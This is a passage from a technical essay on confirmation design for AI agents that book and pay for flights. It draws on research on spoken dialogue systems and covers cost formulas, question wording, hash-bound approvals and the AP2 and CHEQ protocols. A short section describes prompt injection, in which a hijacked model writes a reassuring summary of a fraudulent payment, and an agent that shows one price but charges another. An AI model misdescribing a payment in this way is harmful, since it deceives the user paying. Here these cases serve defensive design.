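A mistake about the destination is more serious. Skantze's example is "I want to go to an ATM". If HIGGINS misunderstood a destination, the user and the system spent an average of 261.6 syllables before the user arrived at the wrong place or stated the goal again. Skantze assumes that recovering a rejected destination takes 15 syllables, and he keeps the other values from the landmark data. Repeating "ATM" takes three syllables. The four expected costs become:

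- accept silently: 261.6 × (1 − *p*)
- confirm implicitly: 3.1 × *p* + 218.7 × (1 − *p*)
- confirm explicitly: 9.35 × *p* + 5.1 × (1 − *p*)
- reject: 15 × *p*

The cheapest response changes as the system becomes more certain:

| Probability correct | Accept silently | Confirm implicitly | Confirm explicitly | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 157.0 | 132.5 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.90 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
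| 0.98 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 14.7 |

Accepting silently and asking explicitly cost the same when *p* is about 0.965, and asking and rejecting cost the same when *p* is about 0.47. The system should therefore accept a destination silently only if it is more than 96.5 per cent certain, ask explicitly between 47 and 96.5 per cent, and reject the destination below 47 per cent. At 90 per cent, it could accept a mailbox silently but should ask about a destination.

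Implicit confirmation is never the best response to the ATM request. It is about six syllables shorter than an explicit question, but when the value is wrong, users miss the error 80 per cent of the time and walk to the wrong place. If they missed fewer than about 66 per cent of these errors, implicit confirmation would become the best choice for some probabilities near 0.965. The best form of confirmation therefore depends on how often users correct errors as well as on the system's confidence.

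Skantze did not test his thresholds on a live system. He estimated the costs from conversations in which HIGGINS used thresholds set by hand, and new thresholds would change those conversations. He therefore suggests repeating the estimate after each change. His equations also cover only one uncertain value at a time. With two uncertain values, the system would have to compare 16 possible responses in four possible states, which requires 64 costs instead of eight.

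His equation for explicit confirmation also assumes that an explicit question always stops the error, because it has no term for users who say yes to a wrong value. That simplification was reasonable for a one-word question about a destination, but it is less so for an agent's summary of two flights, a fare and refund terms, which a user may approve without reading closely.

### A break-even rule for agents

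A simpler calculation for agents can include this kind of oversight. Let *e* be the chance that the action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions the user would catch if asked, *L* the loss from a wrong action, and *A* the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *e* × *L*. If it asks, the user pays *A* every time, and the errors the user misses still cost *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. Asking is therefore worthwhile when:

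*e* × *c* × *L* > *A*

Suppose the agent gets 2 per cent of bookings wrong, the user would catch 80 per cent of those errors when asked to confirm, and reading and answering the question takes 15 seconds. If the user's time is worth €20 an hour, the question costs about €0.08. Asking is worthwhile when the possible loss is more than about €5. For the €420 fare, asking saves an expected €6.72, about 80 times its cost.

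All these values are assumptions, and a designer may have good reason to choose others. The table shows the loss at which asking breaks even for different values of two of them.

| Chance that the action is wrong | User catches 80% of errors | User catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €1.04 | €4.17 |
| 2% | €5.21 | €20.83 |
| 0.5% | €20.83 | €83.33 |
| 0.1% | €104.17 | €416.67 |

The €420 fare is above the break-even point in every cell, though only just in the last one, so the designer doesn't need a precise error rate for this purchase. A precise rate is much more useful for a €30 charge. If the agent is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time, asking about that charge is worthwhile with an attentive user but not with a careless one. Users also become less attentive when an agent asks too often, so each unnecessary question makes the others less effective.

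The loss is the cost of correcting the mistake, which can differ from the purchase price. If the agent books the wrong Saturday flight on a non-refundable fare, the user has to buy another ticket and loses about €420. If the airline would refund everything except a €25 fee, the loss is €25 plus the time it takes to get the refund. A company that runs an agent should also count its own costs, such as the support call that follows. When a loss has no obvious price, as with an email sent to the wrong person, a designer can pick a rough figure or require explicit confirmation for that type of action.

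A user who is looking at the screen will probably answer in about fifteen seconds, but someone who gave the agent a task and went out may not answer for two hours. By then the fare may have risen or the last seat may have gone. This risk counts against asking, but the agent can avoid most of it by placing a free hold on the seat first.

The chance that an action is wrong, *e*, should include every reason the user might have to say no. The agent may have picked the right flight, but the user has not seen the price and may refuse it. If one user in four would turn down a non-refundable €420 ticket, *e* is at least 25 per cent, and asking is worthwhile for any loss above about €0.42.

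The rule doesn't replace the user's permission. A €3 charge may fall below the break-even point, but the user must still have authorised it.

### Where the error probability comes from

Designers of telephone systems could use the speech recogniser to estimate the chance of an error, because most errors started there. Recognition accounted for 84.5 per cent of misunderstandings in RoomLine and 73.5 per cent in Let's Go! The rest came from requests the systems couldn't handle, phrases missing from their grammars, and recordings they cut off at the wrong moment.

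Skantze's equations need calibrated probabilities, and *Making grounding decisions* describes how he checked the scores in HIGGINS. He grouped the recognised words by score and counted how many in each group were correct. Accuracy rose smoothly with the score, so a curve fitted to the counts could turn scores into probabilities. But most of the scores fell near the middle of the range, so they were little help in telling correct words from incorrect ones.

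An agent's confidence could have the same weakness. Suppose an agent reports 95 per cent confidence in every tool call and is right 95 per cent of the time. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help decide which calls to check.

Calibration can also fail when users or conditions change. RoomLine's confidence model gave long utterances low scores because it had learned from earlier calls in which people often tested the system's limits with long requests it could not handle. People in the experiment made sensible long requests, but the model still scored them low, so RoomLine wrongly rejected 17.4 per cent of utterances after an open question, compared with about 2 per cent after other questions. This is partly why Bohus found that it should have accepted every utterance at that point. An agent's scores could become unreliable in the same way after an airline redesigns its website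 or a developer switches to a new model.

An average error rate can also hide large differences between users. RoomLine's recogniser got 20.7 per cent of words wrong for native speakers of English and 42.3 per cent for non-native speakers. A threshold that suits the average caller would let through too many errors for non-native speakers. Agents that take spoken requests still have this problem, and their own mistakes add to it. If the recogniser gets every detail right in 97 per cent of requests and the agent handles 98 per cent of those correctly, about 5 per cent of actions will be wrong.

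When a user types the request, there is no recogniser score to start from, and more kinds of error are possible. The agent may put the wrong date in a tool call, for example, or mistake a one-way fare for a return fare.

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces, and a developer can also ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. Neither number is necessarily the probability that an action is right. The first measures how likely that text is given everything the model has processed so far, so if the model has misread the airline's page, the wrong fare may get the highest probability. Scoring each argument of a call separately also misses mistakes in the plan. A call can have the correct booking number, passenger and date but still cancel Friday's flight too early.

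Developers can check such numbers with Skantze's method by collecting a few hundred past calls of one type, having people mark each as right or wrong, and comparing the results with the agent's confidence. If calls with 98 per cent confidence are right only 90 per cent of the time, developers should use an error rate of 10 per cent. With the earlier assumptions, the break-even loss falls from about €5 to about €1.

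### Deciding without a usable probability

Many designers will have no such data when they launch an agent, but they can start with an overall error rate from a test. In OpenAI's trial of Operator without safeguards, 5 of 100 tasks ended in an error that was not easy to reverse. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2 and 11 per cent. The trial dates from before January 2025, and newer agents may do better. At an error rate of 5 per cent, asking would be worthwhile for any loss above about €2.

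Another approach is to work backwards from the loss. The question stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below:

*e* = *A* / (*c* × *L*)

For the €420 fare, the limit is about 1 error in 4,000 bookings. A designer who wants the agent to buy such tickets without asking needs evidence that its error rate is lower than that. By a standard statistical rule, if a test of *n* cases finds no errors, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. The designer would therefore have to check about 12,000 bookings and find no errors, and might have to repeat the test after each major change to the model. For a €12 baggage fee, the limit is about 1 error in 115, so about 350 cases without an error would be enough.

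It makes sense for the agent to ask before any action that could cause a large loss, however confident it is. Confidence scores are more useful when the possible loss is smaller, because a modest amount of testing can show that the agent is reliable enough to act without asking. Until that testing is done, a designer can choose a fixed amount, such as €5, above which the agent always asks, and raise it as evidence of the agent's reliability accumulates.

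An agent can detect some warning signs without estimating a probability, such as a second Friday booking that also matches the request. A developer can also have the agent interpret the same request twice. If the two attempts select different flights, at least one is probably wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence of a correct reading, because both attempts can contain the same mistake.

Confirmations can also supply the missing data, since each answer marks an action as right or wrong. Bohus tried this with Let's Go! Public, using callers' replies to explicit confirmations to train a confidence model without hand-labelling any calls. The model closed 75 per cent of the gap between a simple baseline and a model trained on hand-labelled calls. An agent's developer could do the same with users' replies to booking questions, but should have people check a random sample of the approved actions,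 because a wrong booking will be logged as correct if the user says yes without reading.

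## Choosing between explicit, implicit and final confirmation

A designer who has decided that an action needs checking must still choose between explicit, implicit and final confirmation. Researchers compared these forms mostly in telephone services for train times and local information. Explicit questions made calls longer, but more calls succeeded with them when speech recognition was poor. When an agent spends money, timing also matters, because the user's objection prevents a mistake only if it comes before the agent commits to the payment.

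### Explicit and implicit confirmation on one telephone line

In 1993 CSELT, a telecommunications laboratory in Turin, ran two dialogue managers with the same speech recogniser in a system that gave Italian train times. Danieli and Gerbino report how callers fared with each in *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*.

The first version used explicit confirmation. When a caller asked to travel from Torino to Milano and the recogniser returned "Trento" for "Torino", the system asked for a yes or no to the whole route. After the caller said no, it checked the departure city separately. The second version used implicit confirmation. When the recogniser returned "Merano" for "Milano", the system asked, "At which time do you want to leave from Merano to Roma?" The caller then had to reject Merano, repeat Milano and give a time in one reply, which the recogniser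 might also get wrong.

The participants in the first trial were twenty paid members of the public who had never used a computerised telephone service. Those in the second were fifteen laboratory staff. All participants tried both versions.

| | Public, explicit | Public, implicit | Staff, explicit | Staff, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful calls | 77.6% | 51.0% | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Average turns | 20 | 11 | 21 | 11 |
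| Average length | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |
| Turns spent on corrections | 10.0% | 27.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% |

Explicit confirmation nearly doubled the number of turns and raised the success rate in both trials, by 27 percentage points for the public and 13 for the staff. Recognition probably explains part of the difference, since the system understood 51 per cent of the public's sentences and 59 per cent of the staff's. The staff were also more cooperative callers.

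The versions differed in more than the form of confirmation. The explicit one also answered questions about fares and on-board services, which lengthened its calls. When something went wrong, it narrowed its questions to a single detail and could fall back on isolated words or spelling. The implicit one stopped after three requests for repetition and referred the caller to a human operator. Some of the gap in success may therefore come from better error recovery rather than the form of confirmation.

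Whether the extra turns were worth it depends on the consequences of a failed call. If callers who fail ring again with the same chance of success, the talking time per success is the average call length divided by the success rate. For the public, this is about 6 minutes 46 seconds with explicit confirmation and 6 minutes 32 seconds with implicit, almost the same. For the staff, it is 5 minutes 20 seconds against 3 minutes 35 seconds, so implicit confirmation was quicker even though it failed more often. This calculation suits a timetable enquiry but not a non-refundable ticket, because the traveller can't get the first €420 back by trying again.

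### One question at the end

Final confirmation avoids most of the extra turns. Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg (2004), in *A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling*, built explicit, implicit and final confirmation into a speech system called CAMMIA and compared their usability. Users preferred final confirmation when the dialogue contained no error and explicit confirmation when an error occurred.

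A designer can't apply this finding directly, because the system has to pick a form of confirmation before anyone knows whether there is an error. But the system can estimate how often a final question will get a "no". If each of four details has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all four are right 66 per cent of the time, so about one final question in three gets a "no". At 60 per cent per detail, all four are right only 13 per cent of the time, so a final question would rarely work. At 99 per cent, all four are right 96 per cent of the time. Final confirmation therefore becomes more attractive as understanding improves, which favours it for agents that work from typed requests.

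Recovery can still be difficult after a caller rejects a final confirmation. TOOT, a research system at AT&T that looked up train times on the web, could run without confirming individual details, but it still stated all the values before each search because the search was slow. Litman and Pan (2000), in *Predicting and Adapting to Poor Speech Recognition in a Spoken Dialogue System*, reproduce a call in which the traveller wanted to reach New York on a Sunday evening. The traveller learned only at the final question that TOOT was about to look for trains to Washington on a Thursday. The traveller said no, TOOT asked "How may I help you?", and the recogniser garbled the next attempt too. The final question had prevented a wrong search, but the traveller then had to correct the city, day and time through the same open prompt that had failed before.

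Final confirmation works best when the agent responds to a "no" by keeping the details the user hasn't disputed, rather than starting again.

### Systems that changed form during the call

If explicit questions help mainly when recognition is poor, a system could ask them only of the callers who need them. Danieli and Gerbino's implicit version could not switch to explicit questions when a call went badly. Later systems could, and one of them had the caller make the switch.

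In *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System*, Litman and Pan let callers say "change strategy" at any point and then choose how the system, TOOT, should confirm what they said and how tightly it should control the conversation. Twenty AT&T summer employees made 80 calls, half of them with this command available. The success rate was 80 per cent with the command and 55 per cent without it. Overall satisfaction, on a scale from 8 to 40, was 31.6 with the command and 26.7 without it.

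Half of the callers in each group started with explicit confirmation and specific questions, such as "Which city do you want to go to?". The others started with open questions and no confirmation of details. Without the command, TOOT recognised 88 per cent of what callers said in the first setting and 58 per cent in the second. Specific questions keep callers' answers within the recogniser's vocabulary, so some of the benefit that designers credit to explicit confirmation may come from the specific questions that usually accompany it.

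For the 2000 study, Litman and Pan made TOOT change its dialogue strategy automatically. It started with open questions and no confirmation. After four utterances it checked the recogniser's scores, and if it classed more than 3 per cent of the utterances as probably misrecognised, it switched to a more cautious strategy. With so few utterances, one bad score was enough to trigger the switch. The first switch introduced implicit confirmation ("I heard you say..."), and a second introduced explicit confirmation with specific questions. TOOT never returned to a less cautious strategy during the call.

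Six novices used this version and six others used one that kept its opening settings. Each made four calls. The average task score, which gave half credit for finding one of two required facts, was 65 per cent with this version and 23 per cent with the other. Calls were also shorter, averaging 13.7 system turns rather than 17.4, though with so few people that difference could be chance.

A result in one of Litman and Pan's footnotes makes the improvement look less dramatic. In the earlier experiment, a version that confirmed explicitly throughout matched the version that started without confirmation and let callers change it, on both success and satisfaction. The automatic version was compared only with the weakest starting point. Litman and Pan suspect that constant explicit confirmation would do less well with experienced callers. That is plausible, but it remains unclear how much switching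 strategies improves on always confirming explicitly.

NJFun, another AT&T system, used its own calls to learn when to confirm. To suggest an outing in New Jersey, it needed an activity, a place and a time of day. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011) let it confirm each detail explicitly or move on, but not confirm implicitly. It also chose between open and specific questions. With two options in each of 42 situations, there were 2⁴² possible policies, too many to try one at a time.

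The method had four steps:

1. NJFun chose at random in every situation during 311 calls by 54 employees.
2. Singh and colleagues counted how often each choice led from one situation to another.
3. They gave a call +1 if the final database search used exactly the right three details, and −1 otherwise.
4. They computed the value of each choice and kept the better one in each situation.

The value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is:

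Q(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × max Q(*s*′, *a*′)

R is the expected immediate reward, which was zero until the end of the call. P is the estimated probability that the next situation will be *s*′. Taking the maximum over *a*′ means assuming that the system makes the best choice from there on. The value of a confirmation question therefore includes expected rewards from successes several turns later.

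The learned policy confirmed mainly when the recogniser's confidence was low. The confidence level above which it stopped asking depended on which of the three details it was checking, the kind of question NJFun had just asked and how well the call had gone so far. In 124 calls by 21 new users, it completed 64 per cent of tasks, compared with 52 per cent under random choices (p = 0.059, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). Completion was higher than under random choices on users' last four tasks (69 per cent against 46) but lower on their first two (55 per cent against 66), although that drop could be due to chance.

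Beating random choice is a weak test, so Singh and colleagues also estimated how some fixed policies would have performed, using the training calls that happened to match them. Calls that matched the learned policy averaged 0.67 on the scale from −1 to +1. Calls with open questions averaged 0.27 with constant confirmation and −0.20 without confirmation. The difference between the learned policy and constant confirmation was not statistically significant, and each average is based on 15 calls or fewer. With specific questions, constant confirmation scored lower than no confirmation, but only five calls matched that policy.

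NJFun could skip confirmations at random because the worst outcome was a list of the wrong museums. A developer can't learn a policy for real purchases this way, though simulated bookings might work. The reward would also have to change, because NJFun treated every failed call the same, and a booking agent needs a much larger penalty for an unwanted ticket than for an abandoned request.

TOOT's rule is easier to borrow. An agent could start with implicit confirmation and switch to explicit questions after the user corrects it once, since telephone errors tended to come in runs. None of these experiments tested corrections as a signal with agents. TOOT varied only how it checked details along the way, and always stated the full set of values before the resource-intensive step. An agent's designer can likewise vary the earlier checks but always have the agent ask for final confirmation, however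 smoothly the conversation has gone.

### What participants had at stake

The callers in the CSELT, TOOT and NJFun experiments had no real trips or outings to lose, so they would have felt the length of a call much more than the harm of a mistake. In NJFun, completion rose by 12 points, but none of the five user ratings changed significantly. Preferences from such experiments are weak evidence about how much checking people would want before paying for a flight.

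The point applies even more strongly to a later experiment, reported in *Towards Personalization of Spoken Dialogue System Communication Strategies* (Gordon, Georgila and colleagues, 2021). In it, 18 people controlled the appliances of a simulated home through text chat while a hidden experimenter produced the replies. Explicit replies stated the result, such as "I turned the washer off", while implicit ones only acknowledged the request, such as "I took care of that for you". Participants rated seven qualities from 1 to 7.

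Explicitness had no significant effect overall, but its effect depended on the assistant's style. A formal assistant scored 5.69 for overall quality when it stated results and 4.90 when it only acknowledged requests. A conversational assistant scored 5.04 and 5.23 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Participants also preferred assistants that made mistakes, rating their overall quality 5.69 on average, against 4.74 for those that made none. Assistants that made mistakes and stated results were rated highest, at 6.17. Gordon and colleagues suggest that quick recovery explains the preference, because the experimenter corrected each mistake in the next turn. In one exchange, the assistant announced volume 8, the user typed "I said 9", and the assistant set it to 9. With 18 participants and so many combinations of ratings and traits, some of these effects may not recur.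 Travellers also probably wouldn't prefer an agent that booked the wrong flight, even if it apologised.

Both kinds of reply in this experiment came after the assistant had acted, so the user could object only to something already done. Neither was therefore a confirmation in the sense used for telephone systems. This does not matter with a loudspeaker, because the user can easily turn it up again.

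### Why implicit confirmation needs a turn before the commit

Older work on information systems also put confirmations into the result. *Modeling Dialogue Control Strategies to Relieve Speech Recognition Errors* gives the example of a caller who asks for the entrance fee of a temple in Kyoto. The system answers, "You can enter Kinkakuji temple by 500 yen", rather than "it's 500 yen". A caller who meant another temple hears the wrong name and asks again. In *Confirmation strategy for document retrieval systems with spoken dialog interface*, Misu, Kawahara and Komatani (2004) let a system confirm either before or after a search, and proposed a score for finding the parts of a request that affect the results. Both designs can confirm late because the user can ignore a wrong answer and repeat the search.

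"I've booked your Saturday flight" has the same grammatical form as the sentence about the temple. It states the agent's understanding without a question. But the user can't object until after the agent has committed the booking, when the airline has taken the €420 and won't refund it.

The expected-cost formulas of Skantze show what this does to the choice. If an objection can only come after the commit, it prevents no misunderstandings, so *f*, the share of wrong values that users let pass, is in effect 1. The expected cost of implicit confirmation minus that of silent acceptance is then:

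[*p* × *I*₁ + (1 − *p*) × (*I*₀ + *M*)] − (1 − *p*) × *M* = *p* × *I*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *I*₀

The harm from a misunderstanding, *M*, cancels out, leaving only the effort of saying and hearing the confirmation, which is always greater than zero. The agent would therefore do better to act without confirming, whatever the probability *p* that it is right, even though acting without confirming was already unacceptable for this purchase.

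A message sent after the booking can reduce the loss from a mistake, as a receipt does, though it can't replace a confirmation. A traveller who learns at once about a wrong booking may still persuade the airline to change it, or may avoid booking a hotel for the wrong night.

A typed request such as "Cancel my Friday flight and book the Saturday one" may contain almost everything the agent needs. The agent can then go straight to payment without asking a question in which it could mention what it understood. Telephone systems seldom had this problem, because they collected details one at a time and each new question gave the caller a chance to respond.

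A progress message gives the user a reliable chance to stop an action only if the agent waits after showing it. An agent might display "Booking the 9.40 on Saturday" while it works, and a user who happens to be watching could press stop. But if the agent pays three seconds later, few people will have read the message, compared it with what they wanted and found the button.

### Cancellation windows

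A designer can give the user time to object after the agent announces an action. The agent can wait before it pays ("I'll book this at 3 p.m. unless you stop me"), or it can pay immediately if the seller allows free cancellation for a while. Waiting risks a higher fare or a lost seat, unless the airline holds the fare and the seat. Free cancellation avoids that risk, although the user may be without the money until the refund arrives.

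Either way, the window helps only if the user sees the message in time. Let *q* be the share of users who do. To favour the window, assume that reading the notice takes no effort and that those who read it catch as many errors as they would if the agent asked them. The window then beats an explicit question when:

(1 − *q*) × *e* × *c* × *L* < *A*

As in the break-even rule for asking, *e* is the chance that the action is wrong, *c* the share of errors a user catches, *L* the loss and *A* the cost of the question. With the values used there (2 per cent, 80 per cent and 15 seconds of the user's time), the required share is:

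| Possible loss | Users who must see the notice in time |
|---|---|
| €12 | 57% |
| €30 | 83% |
| €100 | 95% |
| €420 | 99% |

A developer can set the length of the window from records of how soon users open the agent's messages. If users open 90 per cent of messages within an hour and 99 per cent within a day, an hour is enough for a €30 charge, but a €420 fare needs the full day. A full day may not be available, for example when someone asks on Thursday evening to move a Friday morning flight. An average over all users is also a poor guide to how soon someone who is asleep or on another plane will open a message.

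Cancellation windows are most tempting when the user is away and a question would hold up the task, but that is also when a notice is most likely to go unread. An unanswered question may lose the user the seat, while an unread notice may leave them with the wrong ticket. The risk of an unread notice is often acceptable for a cheap, useful step. For a large payment, it is usually better to wait for an answer and have the airline hold the seat in the meantime.

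The window must also cover everything the user would want back. Suppose the Saturday ticket is refundable for 24 hours, but the agent gives up the Friday seat immediately. A user who objects that evening can get the money back but may be unable to travel on Friday. The agent should keep the Friday booking until the Saturday window has closed, or leave the cancellation out of the scheme.

A user who notices the window but doesn't reply still hasn't accepted the €420 fare, so a designer should treat silence as consent to a purchase only if the user has agreed in advance to that arrangement and to a limit on the amount.

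### A choice for the flight request

Nuance recommends implicit confirmation when confidence is high and an error would do little harm, and explicit confirmation when confidence is low or the application can't undo the action. Nuance also warns that users may miss an error in an implicit confirmation, or feel unsure or reluctant about correcting it. That risk is tolerable for a detail collected along the way if the final confirmation question repeats it.

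For the flight request, suppose that the user wants to fly to Rome and that the airline offers a free hold.

| Step | Form | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Two Friday bookings fit the request | Explicit question about that detail | "Do you mean Friday's 8.15 to Rome?" |
| The agent needs to know a preference | Implicit confirmation inside the question | "Which Saturday flight to Rome suits you, the 9.40 or the 15.20?" |
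| The agent places a free hold | Notice with undo | "I'm holding a seat on the 9.40 until noon tomorrow. You can release it here." |
| The agent is ready to pay and then cancel | Final explicit confirmation, before either call | "Book Saturday's 9.40 for €420, non-refundable, then cancel Friday's 8.15?" |
| Both calls have succeeded | Receipt | "You now have the 9.40 on Saturday and no Friday booking." |

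The agent can skip the first two steps if there is only one Friday booking and one suitable flight. The user then gets a notice about the hold, one question and a receipt. If the user corrects a detail, the agent can ask them to confirm the remaining details explicitly, as TOOT did after a bad recognition score.

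## Writing the question and tying the yes to the transaction

The flight request now depends on one final question. The user must be able to spot a mistake in that question within a few seconds, and the program must ensure that a yes triggers exactly the transaction the question described.

### What the question must contain

For a payment, booking or cancellation, the question should state:

- the action, in a plain verb such as "pay" or "cancel";
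- its object, such as the flight and the passenger;
- the total amount, including fees;
- the other party, especially whoever receives the money;
- the date, with the weekday;
- anything that nobody can undo afterwards;
- every important value that the user did not supply.

Values the user did not supply need the most prominent place, because they are new to the user. In the flight request, these are the exact date, departure time, fare and refund terms.

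An agent may also get a value wrong after the user believes it is settled. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), which proposes a protocol for confirming agents' actions, describes a traveller who debates at length whether to fly business or coach and finally says "go ahead and book it". The agent books business class, which the traveller can't afford. A question that named the cabin and the price would have given the traveller two chances to notice the mistake.

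A purchase can also match every stated wish and still be useless. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing from the American law firm Goodwin, gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all the user's criteria but leaves one hour to clear customs and check the bags in again. No confirmation question can list every such condition. Goodwin notes that making users review the seller's terms before each purchase would reduce legal risk but make the product less attractive.

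A workable test is to include a term in the question if a noticeable share of users would say no if they knew about it. A one-hour connection through customs passes that test, while the type of aircraft usually doesn't. The other terms can go behind a link or, on the phone, be given when the user asks.

### Two poor questions and two good ones

Suppose the airline is called Norda, the two flights are on 9 and 10 October, and Norda will refund €60 of the Friday fare.

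| | Poor | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | "Good news, I've found a Saturday option that suits you. Shall I take care of everything?" | "Norda's 9.40 to Rome on Saturday the tenth costs 420 euros, with no refund. You'd get 60 euros back for Friday's flight. Shall I buy the Saturday ticket and then cancel Friday's?" |
| Screen | "Your trip is ready to update. Continue?" Buttons: "OK", "Cancel" | "Buy: Norda to Rome, Sat 10 Oct, 9.40, economy. Pay: €420 to Norda, no refund. Then cancel: Fri 9 Oct, 8.15, €60 back." Buttons: "Pay €420 and switch flights", "Keep Friday's flight" |

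The poor spoken question gives the user no details to check, so a yes could apply to any flight at any price. On the poor screen, "Cancel" could mean closing the question or cancelling the Friday flight, an ambiguity that buttons avoid when they name their effect.

The good spoken version avoids short fragments, which users of HIGGINS often failed to recognise as confirmations. It also puts the question last, so the user hears the price before answering.

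Research on memory gives a rough idea of how much a spoken question can contain. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, estimated that adults can keep about four separate items in mind. A familiar combination counts as one, so "Saturday's 9.40 to Rome" is about one item if the user has just chosen that flight. The fare, the lack of a refund and the €60 are new, which brings the total to about four.

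That limit may be too strict for a confirmation, since the listener only has to compare each value with what they wanted, not remember it. In *Reducing working memory load in spoken dialogue systems* (Wolters et al., 2009), 48 people booked appointments by voice with nine versions of a system. When the system offered more options per turn and skipped explicit confirmations, people booked faster and succeeded as often. Their working-memory span did not affect how well they recalled the appointment, but people who processed information slowly were less likely to remember all of it. Neither study measured how many wrong details listeners catch, so a limit of three or four new values is a cautious starting point that designers should test by putting deliberate errors in the confirmations.

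A screen can hold more, because the user can look back at it. But a long list makes a wrong value easier to miss, so the amount, the date and the refund terms should still stand out.

### Taking the values from the pending call

If a developer lets a language model write the whole confirmation question, the question may be fluent but fail to reveal an error in the prepared call. Suppose the user wants a flight on Saturday 10 October, but the agent prepares a booking call for Saturday 17 October and asks, "Book Saturday's 9.40 for €420?" The question matches what the user wanted, so they say yes, and the agent sends the airline a booking call for the wrong week.

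This can happen because the model writes the call and the summary separately. The user's request is still in the conversation when the model writes the summary, so the model can easily repeat the request instead of describing the call. A program that copies the date from the pending call would show "Saturday 17 October", and the user could object.

In the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out that a model can give different outputs for the same prompt. They propose leaving search and planning to the model and having fixed rules handle authorisation and settlement. CHEQ and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025, likewise require that confirmation not depend on the language model. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user must approve a purchase on a "trusted surface",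 a screen or app that runs on predictable code and delegates nothing to a language model.

AP2 also has this rule because of prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message takes control of a model. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this, so it treats every model and agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked model could write a reassuring summary of a fraudulent payment, but it couldn't change a question that separate code had built from the payment itself.

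But raw arguments are often unreadable. A booking call may contain only an offer number and a passenger number, with no price or refund terms, so the program has to look up the offer in the seller's data and show the result in plain words. In CHEQ's example, the airline supplies both the value "UA23" and the description "The overnight flight from EWR to MAD", and signs them together.

When the text shown to the user is separate from the data they sign, the two can differ. A sample request in AP2's documentation, for the purchase of a rabbit, contains the price twice, as "USD 150.00" in the text for the confirmation screen and as 15000 cents in the data the user will sign. The agent assembles the whole request, so if the wallet app displayed the text without comparing it with the signed data, a faulty agent could show one price and charge another. A designer should generate the visible price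 from the signed amount, or have code reject the request if the two differ.

### Binding the yes, step by step

Even an accurate question protects the user only if the program carries out what it showed. A developer can ensure this in six steps.

1. **Freeze the arguments.** The program stores the complete calls, together with the price and terms, and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any character of the stored text changes.
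2. **Show them.** It builds the question from the stored copy.
3. **Record the yes.** It saves the answer with the hash, the time, the user's identity and the exact wording of the question.
4. **Let the approval expire.** If Norda holds the fare until noon, a yes given at 11.50 should lapse at noon.
5. **Execute once.** Just before the commit, the program checks the approval against the calls it is about to send and marks the approval as used.
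6. **Ask again after a change.** If the price or any argument differs, the program discards the approval and returns to the first step.

The check in the fifth step is:

hash(calls to be sent) = hash(calls shown), and time < expiry, and the approval is unused

The program must write the arguments in the same order and format each time, because "420" and "420.00" are the same price but have different hashes. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers online shopping more broadly and can carry AP2 approvals, requires a standard format for this reason. The approvals also serve as evidence of consent, so somebody may need to verify them long after the sale.

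The program also has to handle a lost connection. If it sends the payment and receives no reply, the purchase may or may not have gone through, and sending a new payment could buy the seat twice. The program should instead ask Norda whether the booking exists, or retry with a transaction number that Norda uses to recognise duplicates.

When a price changes, the system should say what changed when it asks again: "The fare has gone up from €420 to €436. Do you still want it?" Otherwise, users who have just said yes to almost the same question might do so again without noticing the difference. A lower price also fails the hash check and triggers another question, although few users would object to paying less. A designer can avoid this by having the system ask for approval of "up to €420" and check the price against that ceiling, while still requiring every other argument to match exactly.

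The flight request needs one approval that covers two calls. The program should freeze the booking and the cancellation together, in that order, and send the cancellation only after it receives a booking number for Saturday. If the booking fails, the approval for the cancellation should lapse too.

### CHEQ: the airline asks

In CHEQ ("Confirmation with Human in the Loop Exchange of Quotations"), the company that receives the call, rather than the agent, asks the confirmation question. The draft of 19 October 2025 uses a flight booking as an example.

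The agent sends the booking to the airline. The airline's server detects that the request comes from an agent and checks a policy, such as one requiring confirmation for flights over $100. If the policy applies, the server delays the booking and returns three web addresses: one where the user can confirm, one where the confirmation server can fetch the details, and one where the agent can later collect the result.

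The user's app opens the first address, and the user logs in. The confirmation server, which may belong to the airline or a third party the user trusts, fetches an object that the airline has signed. In the example, this object contains the operation, flight UA23, the date, the $1,200 cost and descriptions for the user. If the user accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and sends the object back, and the airline completes the booking.

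With this design, a model that fails to ask for confirmation or misdescribes the fare can't complete the flight purchase, because the airline waits for a signed approval. The design can also keep data away from the model. For a bank transfer, the agent can call a tool named "transfer funds" with no arguments, and the user then types the account numbers and amount on the bank's own page.

But the airline has to know it is dealing with an agent. The draft suggests looking at the agent's access token, service account or network address. A browser agent that clicks through the airline's ordinary website from the user's own computer may look the same as the user, in which case CHEQ would never start.

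Confirmation is also harder by voice. In Rosenberg and colleagues' CHEQ draft, the voice app fetches the object, reads it aloud, obtains a spoken approval and passes that approval on. The app may run alongside the agent, and a caller can't easily tell which program is speaking. This makes it harder to meet CHEQ's requirement that users can clearly see that the confirmation takes place outside the model. The draft doesn't specify which details to read first.

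CHEQ is unfinished. The sections that should define its messages in detail contain only "Details to be filled in". The draft expired on 22 April 2026 with no listed successor, according to Rosenberg and colleagues' page at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Three individuals proposed it, and no IETF working group had adopted it. Another draft posted to the IETF mentions a "CHEQ-style flow" as one way to obtain a missing human authorisation, so the idea has had some influence.

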